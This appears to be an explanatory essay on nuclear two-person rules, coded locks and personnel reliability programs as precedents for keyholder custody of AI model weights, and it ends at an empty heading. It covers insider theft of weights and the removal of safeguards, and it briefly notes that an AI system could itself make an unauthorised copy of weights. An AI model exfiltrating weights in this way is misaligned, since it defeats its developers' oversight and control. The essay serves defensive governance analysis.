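# The nuclear two-person rule and personnel reliability programs as precedents for AI weight keyholders

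## Model weights, keyholders and the comparison with nuclear custody

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone performs a sensitive task involving nuclear weapons, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. The US government uses personnel reliability programs to select the people who perform these tasks, keep evaluating them, and remove those who no longer qualify. Both are meant to prevent any one person from misusing a weapon. AI companies have adopted similar controls over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and some writers want people outside the company to hold keys as well. How much AI companies can learn from nuclear experience depends on what the nuclear controls prevent and how closely model weights resemble warheads.

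### Why a copy of the weights matters

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough to use. The US research organisation RAND (2024) treats the weights as the combined product of all the costly ingredients of a model: data, computing power and refinements of method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old.

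*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, says the product of all this spending amounts to a single computer file. Anyone who obtains the file is in much the same position as if they had trained the model themselves. According to RAND, a thief also needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). It noted that more employees know the architecture and that an attacker might work it out from the weights anyway.

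A copy also puts the model beyond its developer's control. While a company runs a model on its own machines, customers only send in questions and receive answers, and the company can watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the model on, and the developer may never find out. The paper discusses deliberate publication, but the same applies to a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

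### What it means to hold a key

A keyholder is a person whose consent is required, by technical controls and not just by policy, to use, copy or change the weights in some specified way. An engineer who tries to copy the weights without that consent gets nothing usable, whereas one who ignores a company policy to ask first still gets the file.

Encryption is the most direct way to bring this about. The company scrambles the stored weights so that no one can use them without a secret number, the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model inside a secured environment, but they need a decryption key from an outside body to deploy it or move it elsewhere. The paper concedes that this lock does not stop a developer from misusing the model inside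 that environment. A key restricts only the acts that require it, so its value depends heavily on which acts those are.

Requiring keyholders to approve ordinary use would be impractical, because commercial models have to be available online at all hours and no human being could approve each customer's every question. Keyholder approval is better suited to rarer acts, such as copying the weights out of the secured environment, releasing them, or running a version without safeguards. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, suggests requiring permission from several parties to run a version without safeguards. It is harder to decide whether changes to the weights should need approval, because technical staff retrain models all the time for research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a shared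 "start switch" for large training runs, which would apply before any weights exist, but presents the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

A lone keyholder can fall ill, lose the key or take a bribe. Threshold custody deals with this by splitting control so that any *k* of *n* keyholders must agree. Suppose any two of three keyholders, Ana, Ben and Chi, must agree, and the key is the number 7. Whoever sets up the system picks a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each keyholder one point on it: Ana gets (1, 10), Ben (2, 13) and Chi (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so Ana and Chi can compute the slope, (16 − 10) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3, and step back from Ana's point to the axis to get 10 − 3 = 7. Ana alone cannot tell which number is the key, because lines through her point can meet the axis at any height. (Real systems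 use enormous numbers and modular, or "clock", arithmetic, which ensures that a single share reveals nothing about the key.) A threshold of three works the same way with a parabola, which three points determine. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (2026) applies secret sharing to a related problem, protecting the key that verifies a model's hidden mark of origin, so that only a group of at least *t* participants can rebuild it.

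When using the key requires two of three keyholders, one corrupt keyholder cannot act alone and one absent keyholder cannot halt work. However, any two who collude can do whatever the key permits, and blocking an action takes two refusals. Another weakness of the arithmetic above is that once Ana and Chi have recovered the number 7, either of them can write it down. Multisignature protocols avoid this by requiring new approvals for each action. A more ambitious approach is to divide the model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses "model splitting", in which each party holds a different portion of the weights and nobody can run the whole model without the others, but lists it as an unsolved problem.

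The mathematics does not determine who the keyholders should be. They could be two engineers on the same team or members of rival organisations. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hypothetical "Alpha Institute" that grants a "Beta Institute" some direct control over Alpha's use of a new AI technology. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sharing control in this way makes it harder for one actor to do something drastic alone, but also gives everyone with a veto a great deal of power.

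### Nuclear custody and the always/never problem

In the United States, Air Force and Navy units have physical custody of deployed nuclear weapons but no authority to decide whether to use them. Only the president can make that decision, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains. A chain of messages, codes and people connects the president to those units, and most of what follows concerns that chain.

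The standard account of what the chain has to achieve comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017), his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, describes what he calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, even after a devastating surprise attack, because an enemy who thought a first strike could disable them would have a reason to strike first. They must also never be used accidentally or without authorisation, since even one detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilisation.

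Several mechanisms serve the "never" side. Sensors inside a weapon prevent detonation unless it goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change expected in its intended use, so a bomb dropped by accident does not explode. Authentication procedures check that an order comes from the national command authority and "not some rogue element". Permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks, keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. PALs are the closest nuclear equivalent to encrypted weights, since a thief could possess the weapon or the weights and still be unable to use them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also makes this comparison, but it describes PALs as requiring several authorised people, which is less precise than Feaver's account. The lock itself requires only the code, and procedures determine how many people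 it takes to obtain and enter it. In his testimony, Feaver ranks procedure above hardware, and the reliability of the people above both.

Strengthening one side of the dilemma tends to weaken the other. The plainest historical example is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach him. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Pre-delegation protected "always", because the weapons could still be used if the president were killed. But a commander with this authority needed everything required to issue a legitimate launch order, so he could also make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers therefore add a third demand, that civilians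 control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others, and describe the American system as a series of compromises among the three.

Threshold custody involves the same trade-off. If Ana, Ben and Chi must all agree, a rogue has to corrupt all three, but work stops whenever one of them is ill. If any one of them can act alone, work can continue through absences, but a rogue needs to corrupt only one person. At an AI company, the pressure for "always" comes from customers and researchers rather than from fear of a first strike. A delay therefore loses the company money and time instead of inviting an attack, but the pressure still has consequences. Feaver warned the senators of a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways around them, possibly without their superiors' knowledge.

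The dilemma also presupposes that there are proper orders and that the system can recognise them. Writers define "proper" slightly differently. In his testimony, Feaver refers to unauthorised use, while War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, describes the "never" half as no launch without a legal order. Authentication tests only whether an order came from the president, and an order that did could still be unlawful or mad.

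### Rogue insiders and leadership misuse

A rogue insider is someone inside an organisation who acts against its orders. For example, an engineer at an AI company who has run up debts might take money from a foreign intelligence service and try to copy the model weights to an outside server. If the transfer requires a colleague's approval, a colleague who sees no reason for it can refuse and report him. The nuclear counterpart is a missile officer who tries to launch without an order and fails because a second officer refuses to take part.

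Leadership misuse is misuse ordered by those who run the organisation, through its normal channels. Suppose the chief executive of the same company asks for a private copy of the model with its safeguards removed and its logging switched off, saying it will help him work faster. The head of security and her deputy both approve the request because it comes from the person entitled to make it, and the record shows the two approvals the rule requires. Similarly, a president might order a nuclear strike in order to stay in office. The order passes authentication, and two officers confirm it and carry it out together. In both cases, the two-person rule works as intended but does not prevent the misuse.

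The two threats differ in whether the person acts through proper channels, regardless of rank. A chief executive who sneaks a copy past his own security staff is a rogue insider, and so is a general who launches on his own initiative. A second person is an obstacle to both. When an order comes through proper channels, the second person helps carry it out unless he or she is willing to refuse. Commanders with pre-delegated authority were a borderline case, because their subordinates could not have told a rogue order from a valid one.

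The first threat has better evidence than the second. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who differed sharply about many forms of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The pages held chip designs and training software, not weights, but the case shows that recruitment happens. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that the rogue who makes and distributes an unauthorised copy could be an AI system.

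Concern about leadership misuse so far rests mostly on argument. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to powerful models and that employees would find it hard to stop them. It concludes that security has to hold against even the most senior insiders. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) is mainly about secret tampering, but its reasoning also applies to misuse by leaders. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that ought to catch them. Junior staff can work directly with the weights without attracting the attention that an executive does. The paper's precedents for executive abuse are Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud, none of which involved AI.

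### Three views and the two questions that divide them

People draw three different lessons from nuclear custody for the control of model weights. Some think AI companies should copy it, because two-person control and continuous vetting are proven ways to keep a single insider from doing catastrophic harm. Others distrust nuclear controls as a check on leaders, because those controls exist to ensure that valid orders from the top are carried out. A third group thinks the most dangerous acts should require a second key, held by someone the leader does not command.

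Much of the disagreement depends on whether keyholders would refuse an order from the top. If they usually would, two conscientious employees offer some protection against a bad chief executive as well as a bad engineer, which weakens the case for giving a key to someone outside the company. If they usually would not, keys held inside the company do little more than protect the leader's control of the weights. The other question is whether weights can be held the way warheads are. A warhead is in one place at a time and guards can count it, whereas a company has to run its weights on many machines at once to earn anything from them. A key protects the weights only if every usable copy requires it.

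## How the two-person rule works in nuclear custody and launch

### What the rule requires

The US military calls the two-person rule the two-person concept. Its best-known public statement is Air Force Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). The rule is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system, or a critical component such as a missile guidance set.

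Each member of a two-person team must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), trained in nuclear surety (the military's word for safety, security and control taken together), and assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's surety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. This last condition matters because a visiting electrician, for example, could watch a missile technician sabotage a warhead and notice nothing. The Air Force therefore admits the electrician only with a complete team as escort, so a one-person repair requires at least three people.

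The rule applies in no-lone zones, areas that no one may occupy alone. A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he touches nothing. However, a member of a larger team may go alone into a lavatory inside the zone, provided it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is. Team members must step in at once to stop a wrong procedure and then report it to a supervisor.

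The Air Force allows crews to depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but war plan exercises do not count as emergencies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which applies the two-person requirement to all the services, prohibits anyone from using a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in an emergency. It also requires US forces to keep custody of a weapon until such an order permits its transfer to an ally.

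The U.S. Air Force replaced Instruction 91-104 with its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) in March 2020 and amended the new text in April 2022. The conditions for team members are nearly identical, but the stated aim is more modest. The 2013 text was meant to "make sure" that a lone individual could not do wrong, while the current one is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" to do so. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) similarly defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without any absolute assurance.

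The current Air Force text also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers secret information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority, including ways around its protections. A person who knows those methods might be able to use them in front of a partner who would not recognise them.

### Why the rule and the locks appeared

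The two-person rule and the coded lock both date from around 1960, when the United States was spreading nuclear weapons across many bases, some on allied territory, and keeping them ready for use at short notice. Newer designs were also simpler to arm. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (October 1958), the RAND analyst Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making wider use of the environmental sensors that keep a weapon inert outside its intended flight.

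The military was reluctant to put coded locks on nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and commanders feared that a lock might fail, or its code might not arrive, during a war. Congress's atomic energy committee was more worried about the weapons in Europe. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies, and Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, began a crash programme to develop the locks. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for US nuclear weapons in Europe.

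That order did not cover US-based bombers and missiles. According to The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018), most American nuclear weapons had no coded locks throughout the 1960s, and dozens of officers could have launched the first integrated war plan. In that period the US relied mainly on people and procedures to prevent an unauthorised strike.

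### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The two-person rule is most elaborate in the Minuteman III, the current American land-based missile. The missiles sit in unmanned silos, miles from the underground launch control centres that operate them. According to *Nuke Field Vigilance* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a squadron has 50 missiles and five centres, and the two officers who crew each centre are normally responsible for ten missiles.

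A launch crew spends most of its time waiting, and one of the two officers may sleep. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) permits this because locks and numbered seals substitute for the sleeping officer. A two-person team installs the seals on the launch panels and other sensitive equipment, and a team inspects them at every change of crew. Both officers must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act if the container of authentication codes is unlocked, if the seals on a component are in doubt, if the blast door is unsecured or, with narrow exceptions for senior commanders, if anyone else is in the room.

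The president's launch order contains the codes needed to authenticate it and unlock the weapons. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, explains that the order goes directly to the commanders who will carry it out. In the launch centre, an alarm sounds and the crew hears or reads a coded message. The two officers then open a safe and take out a sealed authenticator, a packet containing a code. Each officer can open only one of the safe's two locks. If the code in the message matches the code in the packet, the order is genuine. Both officers must make this check before either begins to launch.

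The crew next enables the missiles by sending a code that makes them ready to accept a launch command. An Air Force code controller quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares this to cocking a pistol. The key turn comes next. In the older centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the officers took two keys from a small red safe, strapped themselves into their chairs and turned the keys in unison. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same distance for the Minuteman II. Today's officers sit side by side, but the crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, and one officer does not have enough hands to do that alone.

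A crew's key turn sends one "launch vote" to the missiles, and a prompt launch takes two votes from two separate crews. Wiese's article, which comes from an Air Force public affairs office, gives this number, and so does the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, which describes a 2016 exercise. An airborne command post can supply the second vote. When both votes come from a squadron's five centres, the system is a 2-of-5 scheme in the terms of threshold custody, and at least four of the ten officers on duty must take part because each vote requires both members of a crew.

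Other launch centres can stop a launch by sending an "inhibit" command. U.S. Air Force safety rules normally require at least two centres to be monitoring each silo and able to send this command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must start inhibiting immediately. The rules also set a "one-vote timer" to at least 30 minutes, so that other crews have time to notice and cancel a single launch command. This implies that a single vote could eventually take effect if nobody cancelled it. The code controller's assurance to Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves" therefore seems to depend on a crew in at least one other centre being alive and alert. The timer looks like a concession to the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, since a lone surviving crew could still carry out a valid order after an attack had destroyed the other centres.

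The Air Force closes this gap in peacetime. If only one centre can monitor and inhibit the squadron's missiles, its crew must clear the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the inhibit code. If a crisis requires a single centre to regain the ability to launch, two complete crews must be inside it, and both must authenticate the order.

Inhibiting a launch works much better against a rogue crew than against a valid order. Wiese reports that several centres acting together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. If all the underground crews were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. A crew that refuses to take part withholds its own vote but cannot block the squadron's launch.

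### What coded locks add

The two-person rule prevents misuse by one person, but not by two officers who collude. A coded lock works even if everyone holding the weapon is corrupt, because they do not have the code.

The Department of Defense distinguishes several safeguards against unauthorised use. A permissive action link (PAL) is built into the warhead or bomb and blocks the circuits that prepare it for arming. Land-based missiles have a separate "positive enable system", which requires a code before launch. Popular accounts tend to call both PALs. Some weapons can also disable their own critical parts on command or when they sense tampering. The department claims only that warhead locks delay an unauthorised detonation. A thief with enough time and knowledge might defeat the lock, so guards still have to recover a stolen weapon before that happens.

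The codes for the locks also need protection, so the Air Force splits knowledge of them. No individual, courier team or installation team may have access at one time to a combination of codes that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon, and a two-person team must control any device that contains readable codes. Technicians visit every centre and silo each year to replace the missile codes, which takes days because a team can finish only about ten a day.

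People have long disputed whether the early Minuteman codes were secret. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, said that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command then in charge of the missiles, had set the codes to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch, and that crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their checklist until 1977. The Air Force later told the House Armed Services Committee that no one had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair's account is plausible given how strongly the command had resisted locks, but the public evidence does not settle the matter. If he was right, the locks gave no protection for years against the people they were meant to keep out, because those people knew the code.

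### The arithmetic of pairing

The case for requiring a second person seems very strong if the two people's choices are independent. If each has a 0.001 probability of attempting misuse in a given year, the probability that both attempt it is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Real partners are not independent. They share a workplace, a commander and perhaps a grievance, and one may recruit or threaten the other. Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely their conduct goes together: it is 0 if knowing what one does tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always do the same thing. To find its effect, score each person 1 for an attempt and 0 otherwise. Each score then has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of two such scores is the correlation times that variance, and the probability that both are 1 is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

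P(both attempt misuse) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.05, this gives 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.000999, or about 51 in a million. A correlation that most people would call negligible makes a conspiracy about 50 times likelier than it would be with no correlation. The table gives results for other values. All the inputs are illustrative, and none comes from data on actual nuclear crews.

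| Correlation *r* | Both attempt misuse, per million pairs (*p* = 0.001) | Same, after better vetting (*p* = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

*r* is roughly the probability that a would-be rogue will find his partner willing. The exact probability is the formula divided by *p*, which is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), or about 5.1 per cent when *r* is 0.05. If one rogue in 20 could persuade a colleague, the fourth row of the table therefore applies instead of the first.

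The table also shows how vetting and pairing interact. If partners were independent, halving *p* would cut the danger to a quarter. Once *r* is much larger than *p*, halving *p* only halves the danger, and working on *r* becomes more useful. Even if no one becomes more trustworthy, cutting *r* from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the figure from 51 to 11.

Several Air Force rules can be read as ways to keep *r* low, although the service does not describe them that way. Two people who hold only interim PRP certification may not form a team. People who control entry to a no-lone zone may not form a team with anyone inside it. Before certain launch tests, people who were not on the team that prepared a silo must do its final inspection. Requiring a second crew's vote probably lowers *r* the most, because that crew sits in another centre miles away. If each crew has a 51-in-a-million chance of colluding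 and the two crews are correlated at 0.05, the same formula gives about a 2.5-in-a-million chance that both collude. That is about a twentieth of the risk with one crew, but far higher than the one in a trillion obtained by treating all four people as independent.

The bottom row of the table describes two people who always act alike, so the second person adds no protection. Two officers come close to this when leaders misuse their authority to send an authenticated order, because both have trained to carry out any such order.

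### The Minot flight of 2007

The same reasoning applies to carelessness. A system with several checks looks very safe if the checks fail independently, but much less so if whatever causes one to fail also causes the next to fail. The best-known American example began on 29 August 2007 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota.

The Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and flying the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in batches of 12, six under each wing of a B-52 bomber. The missiles were supposed to carry dummy warheads. One set of six still had its nuclear warheads, because planners had changed which missiles were to go and the paper schedule used at the storage bunker did not show the change. A transport crew towed the missiles away before the bunker's handlers had finished inspecting them, and did not make its own check. The control centre that tracked munitions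 approved the move without verifying the missiles' status. The next morning the bomber's radar navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which had dummy warheads, and signed for all 12.

The bomber had stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It then flew to Barksdale, in Louisiana, and stood there for about nine more hours, again without those guards. That evening a member of the unloading crew noticed something odd about some of the missiles, and a supervisor confirmed that they were nuclear. By then the weapons had been out of the bunker for about 36 hours, and nobody at Minot had realized they were gone.

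Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four checks at Minot fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million flights. But if, after one check fails, each later check has an even chance of failing because the crew assumes someone has already looked, all four fail once in 800 flights (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Nobody knows the true figures, but an event like this is much easier to explain if the failures are linked.

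The flight also showed that the two-person rule depends on crews knowing they are handling a nuclear weapon. Once the people at Minot believed the missiles were harmless, they had no reason to set up a no-lone zone around the bomber or ask for guards. Anyone near it might have had the chance to tamper alone that the rule exists to prevent, and nobody would have reported a violation.

After its own investigation, the Air Force in October 2007 blamed an erosion of weapons-handling standards at both bases and described the episode as isolated. It removed several commanders, withdrew dozens of airmen's certification to work with nuclear weapons, and said the public had never been in danger. In 2008, a Defense Science Board task force under the retired general Larry Welch examined higher levels of the hierarchy and traced the failure to a decline in attention to the nuclear mission since the end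 of the Cold War. A separate task force under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, reached a similar conclusion about the Air Force that year.

These explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether replacing people would help. If a few airmen were careless, replacing them should solve most of the problem. But if the whole service had come to treat nuclear work as routine, their replacements would probably be careless in the same way and at the same time. The second explanation fits the events better, because people in several jobs, from two bases, all failed within a day. The Air Force's later changes suggest that it partly agreed. It prohibited units from storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together and required placards on the non-nuclear ones. Both measures address the shared cause of the failures, the mistaken belief about what the missiles carried, rather than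 simply adding another inspector.

### Sagan's objection to redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, had explained before the Minot flight why extra checks can help less than expected. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear force. His 2004 article, "The Problem of Redundancy Problem", considered proposals to protect nuclear sites by adding guards and argued that more guards may produce less security.

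One of his reasons is that people become less careful when they know that others are checking the same thing. Suppose an inspector working alone misses one fault in a hundred. Adding an equally careful and fully independent second inspector would reduce the misses to one in 10,000. But if each relies on the other and starts to miss one fault in ten, the pair misses one in a hundred, the same as the first inspector alone. If they become even less careful, the pair misses more faults than the first inspector did alone.

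Each additional guard also raises the chance of hiring a traitor. If, for illustration, one guard in a thousand is a traitor, a site with ten guards has about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one, and a site with 100 guards has about a 9.5 per cent chance. This risk matters a great deal if any guard can open the gate alone, and much less if opening it takes two. Sagan's argument is therefore stronger against adding people with access than against requiring a second person's agreement. The Department of Defense seems to accept the point about access, since its general safety rules require units to keep the number of people who perform nuclear operations to the minimum the work allows.

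Sagan also warned that backups can lead an organisation to take greater risks, because its managers feel protected, and that a single hidden cause can defeat several safeguards at once. An Air Force evaluator told Wiese that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". Even if this is true, it does not answer Sagan, because several failures can still happen together, as they did at Minot when the warheads were put on the bomber and flown to Louisiana.

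The main reply comes from researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", among them Todd La Porte of the University of California, Berkeley. They observed aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where people do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. In their account, overlapping checks succeed when an organisation trains constantly, rewards people for reporting mistakes and expects even junior staff to speak up, because redundancy then makes workers more attentive to one another. Sagan doubts that nuclear organisations can reliably learn this way, because secrecy and fear of blame give people reasons to hide errors. Carrier crews also have an advantage over nuclear crews because they launch and recover aircraft all day and soon find out when something is going wrong, whereas a nuclear crew may spend an entire career without meeting a real intruder or a rogue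 colleague.

The historical record does not settle the disagreement between the system's defenders and its critics. There has been no known unauthorised nuclear detonation, as the defenders would expect. But Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts 13 close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation, and that count can include only the ones that became known. Those cases could be read as evidence that the last safeguard worked or that the earlier ones failed.

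The Minot flight provides some evidence for each side. As Sagan would have predicted, the crews let six warheads through when each had reason to think that someone else had checked. The people who finally caught the error were also a backup, but they worked at another base and had not helped prepare the missiles. They inspected the missiles under the wing instead of relying on the signatures from Minot.

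## How personnel reliability programs select, watch and remove people

Two-person teams protect a weapon only if their members are unlikely to fail together. Dumas (2001) points out that moving a task from individuals to groups does not by itself guard against error, illness or malice. Boredom, isolation, drinking and prolonged stress can affect a whole crew. The Defense Department uses the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to find such problems before they endanger a weapon.

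The main rules are in the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), amended in May 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints that manual with additions, some of which are stricter.

### From selection to certification

In the Air Force, selection starts with the job. Commanders must designate every nuclear post as critical or controlled, and review the list every year. A post is critical if its holder has access to a weapon and knows enough to tamper with it unnoticed, could directly or indirectly cause a launch, or handles the codes and authenticators. Minuteman launch officers and bomber pilots hold critical posts. Controlled posts are for people who have access without the technical knowledge, such as crane operators, and for people who control entry to weapons areas. Clerks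 and cooks in the same units need no certification.

The Air Force starts screening Park before she moves to her new base. A central personnel office has 60 days from the notice of her assignment to decide, with her new unit, whether she meets the standards. For junior ranks like hers, the office may reject a candidate without consulting the new commander. If she passes, her old base must keep monitoring her until she arrives and tell the new base about anything relevant to her reliability.

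A critical post requires eligibility for Top Secret information and a deeper background investigation than a controlled post, which requires only Secret eligibility. Park must complete a new security questionnaire every five years, and the government checks her records for new problems in between. If her post is designated for nuclear command and control, she may also face random polygraph tests.

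At the new base, a clinician trained for the program reviews Park's health and dental records. If the records are inadequate, the clinician evaluates her, adding a mental health consultation if there is reason for one. Her commander reads her personnel file, and she takes a drug test within 30 working days of her first certification. The commander must then interview her in person, separately from any welcome briefing. He explains the standards and her duty to report her own and her colleagues' problems.

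The commander, whom the manual calls the certifying official, makes the decision. A more senior "reviewing official" must first have certified him through the same process. The manual tells him to use "overall common sense judgment" and to consider the whole person, so he weighs most of the criteria rather than treating them as pass-or-fail tests.

### What qualifies and disqualifies a person

*DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), the Department of Defense policy that the manual carries out, requires candidates to be US citizens who are dependable, alert, competent at the job and able to adapt, including in an emergency. They must also have emotional stability, good social adjustment, integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Wellerstein (2018), in *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, found the same list in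 the policy's November 2017 version.

The manual lists nine areas where commanders should look for trouble: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computers. For each, it also lists circumstances that might excuse the problem or call for another chance. Heavy debt is a warning sign because it could tempt someone to sell secrets, but it counts for less if it came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the person is paying it off. Marijuana use before joining the military does not necessarily rule a person out.

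The commander must reject or remove anyone who has trafficked in drugs, has ever used a drug that can cause flashbacks, has a severe substance use disorder, has lost a security clearance, or has failed to complete treatment for an alcohol disorder. The Air Force adds a positive drug test that an investigation has substantiated. The remaining mandatory ground is the commander's own loss of confidence in the person's reliability, which, unlike the others, depends on his opinion.

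### Watching, suspending and removing

Certification begins a period of observation that lasts as long as Park holds the post. The need for this has long been clear. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a 1963 finding that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved people who showed no psychiatric disturbance when they were first assigned. The work can also wear people down. By Abrams's account, a launch officer might spend up to a year of a four-year tour underground, and submarine crews worked an 18-hour cycle that the human body cannot adjust to.

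Park's commander must therefore observe her often, and she must agree to let him and the medical staff see her relevant medical, police, employment and credit records. If she spends more than 60 days somewhere her superiors cannot evaluate her, the Air Force screens her records for that period and the commander interviews her again before she returns to duty. She takes a drug test every calendar year.

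Much of the monitoring depends on people reporting on themselves and each other. Park must tell her superiors about anything that might affect her own reliability, and about any colleague in the program whose behavior seems to affect theirs. Failing to report can count against her. This duty may also make conspiracy harder, because anyone who tries to recruit a partner must reveal the plan to someone who is required to report it.

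When a problem appears, the commander can suspend Park from nuclear duty without starting to remove her from the program. A suspension lasts up to three months, and he can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. If the problem still affects her reliability, the Air Force requires him to finish decertifying her within that year. Decertification goes on her permanent record. The commander must give her written reasons within 15 working days of his decision, and the reviewing official then examines the case and may overrule him.

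Decertification can be reversed if its cause no longer exists. For example, a person removed for an alcohol disorder must complete intensive treatment, comply strictly with aftercare for a year, and pass a new screening and psychological evaluation. The request for reinstatement then goes to the head of the service or an office acting on the head's behalf, well above the commander who removed the person.

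The need to keep forces ready can weaken these controls. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993) acknowledged that following its procedures in wartime "may be impractical", especially in a combat theater, and told the services to choose the most reliable people they could. Unscreened people might therefore have handled nuclear weapons during a war, when a mistake mattered most.

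### The Energy Department's stricter schedule

The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants design, build and dismantle warheads, runs a separate Human Reliability Program (HRP). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) calls it analogous to the PRP. The HRP's rules, set out in the federal regulation 10 CFR Part 712, rely more on scheduled examinations than the PRP's do.

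An HRP certification must be renewed every year. Each renewal involves a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. A psychologist interviews every worker annually and gives a written psychological test at the start and every third year after that. PRP certification, by contrast, does not expire every year, and workers have a mental health consultation only when something suggests they need one.

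HRP workers also face at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months. If a breath test shows an alcohol concentration of 0.02 per cent or more, the worker must go home and may not do HRP work for 24 hours. The Air Force's PRP manual requires yearly drug tests but no routine alcohol tests, so the program relies on colleagues, clinicians and the police to notice drinking.

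The HRP resembles what one of the PRP's main critics wanted. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that the Defense Department had not adopted standard psychological tests, a physician's examination for every candidate, or an interview designed to assess emotional stability. An annual interview gives a psychologist a chance to notice a change that colleagues have missed or ignored. It is less likely to catch someone who becomes unstable a month later or who can appear calm for an hour.

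### What the decertification figures show

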